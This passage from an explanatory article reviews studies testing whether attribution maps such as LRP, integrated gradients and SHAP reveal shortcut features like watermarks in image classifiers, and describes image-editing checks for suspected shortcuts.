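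The study is also limited to one basic network design, default settings for the attribution methods, and a single bright watermark. It does not measure the importance of the cats and dogs themselves, which may equal or exceed the watermark's. Nor does it check whether the balanced networks used the watermark as a suppressor. Its finding that salience outweighs suppression may therefore not hold where suppression matters more, as in the 64-pixel images, whose variation was nearly all noise.

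The original horse case is a partial counterexample. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP-αβ with the same settings, yet their neural network's map did not respond to the tag. That network had first been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, whereas the cat and dog networks started from random weights. *READ* (2026), a study of video classifiers, also found that randomising the weights substantially changed the maps of every attribution method it tested. A map can therefore depend on the network and still be poor evidence of a shortcut.

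### Other tests of the same inference

Several independent studies have tested whether maps reveal shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag to X-rays of hands and compared networks that relied on it with networks that did not. They measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map showing only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. With integrated gradients, the average similarity was 0.67 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 for the others. For photographs of dog breeds, the figures were 0.79 and 0.77.

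In the same study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who saw gradient maps of a classifier with a shortcut gave it a median rating of 3 out of 5, even when the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise the similarity measure, which gave maps of pure noise a score of 0.97 in their own test. They instead trained a classifier to tell from a map whether the network behind it used a shortcut. On networks it had not seen, it was right 80 percent of the time for a small square and 83 percent for a stripe, against 50 percent for guessing. The maps therefore contain information that people often cannot see. But the networks without a shortcut had trained on clean images, so the classifier may have detected that the square was new to them. Novelty also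 had a large effect in the cat and dog experiment. A comparison with balanced networks would be a better test.

Maps can also fail to highlight a shortcut. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021) assigned random labels to photographs of birds and then altered the images of one class, for example with a watermark or a blur. Only the alteration could then predict the label, so an accurate network had to use it. SHAP did best, but on average it placed only 69 percent of the importance on altered areas that covered 40 percent of the image. That is a relative importance of about 1.7, the same as SHAP's score for a watermark with no information about cats or dogs.

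Comparing importance maps from several networks may work better than reading one map. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) rank image regions by average importance for three networks: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one that predicts the suspected shortcut, such as a patient's sex. Features that stand out in every map should affect all three rankings, so the comparison can partly correct for them. The resulting measures changed with how strongly the shortcut was tied to the class in training. But the method needs labels for the shortcut, so it is better suited to testing a suspected shortcut than to finding an unknown one.

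Editing the photograph is simpler when the suspected shortcut is a visible mark. Pasting in a watermark changes the pixels on and beside the animal together. If the network only subtracts the watermark, its output should stay the same, but if it uses the watermark as a shortcut, its output should move towards "dog". An unfamiliar mark can also change the output, so the tester should check whether the mark is more common in one class of the training data. Lapuschkin and colleagues made both checks, so their conclusion about the Fisher vector classifier does not depend on the map that led them to the tag.
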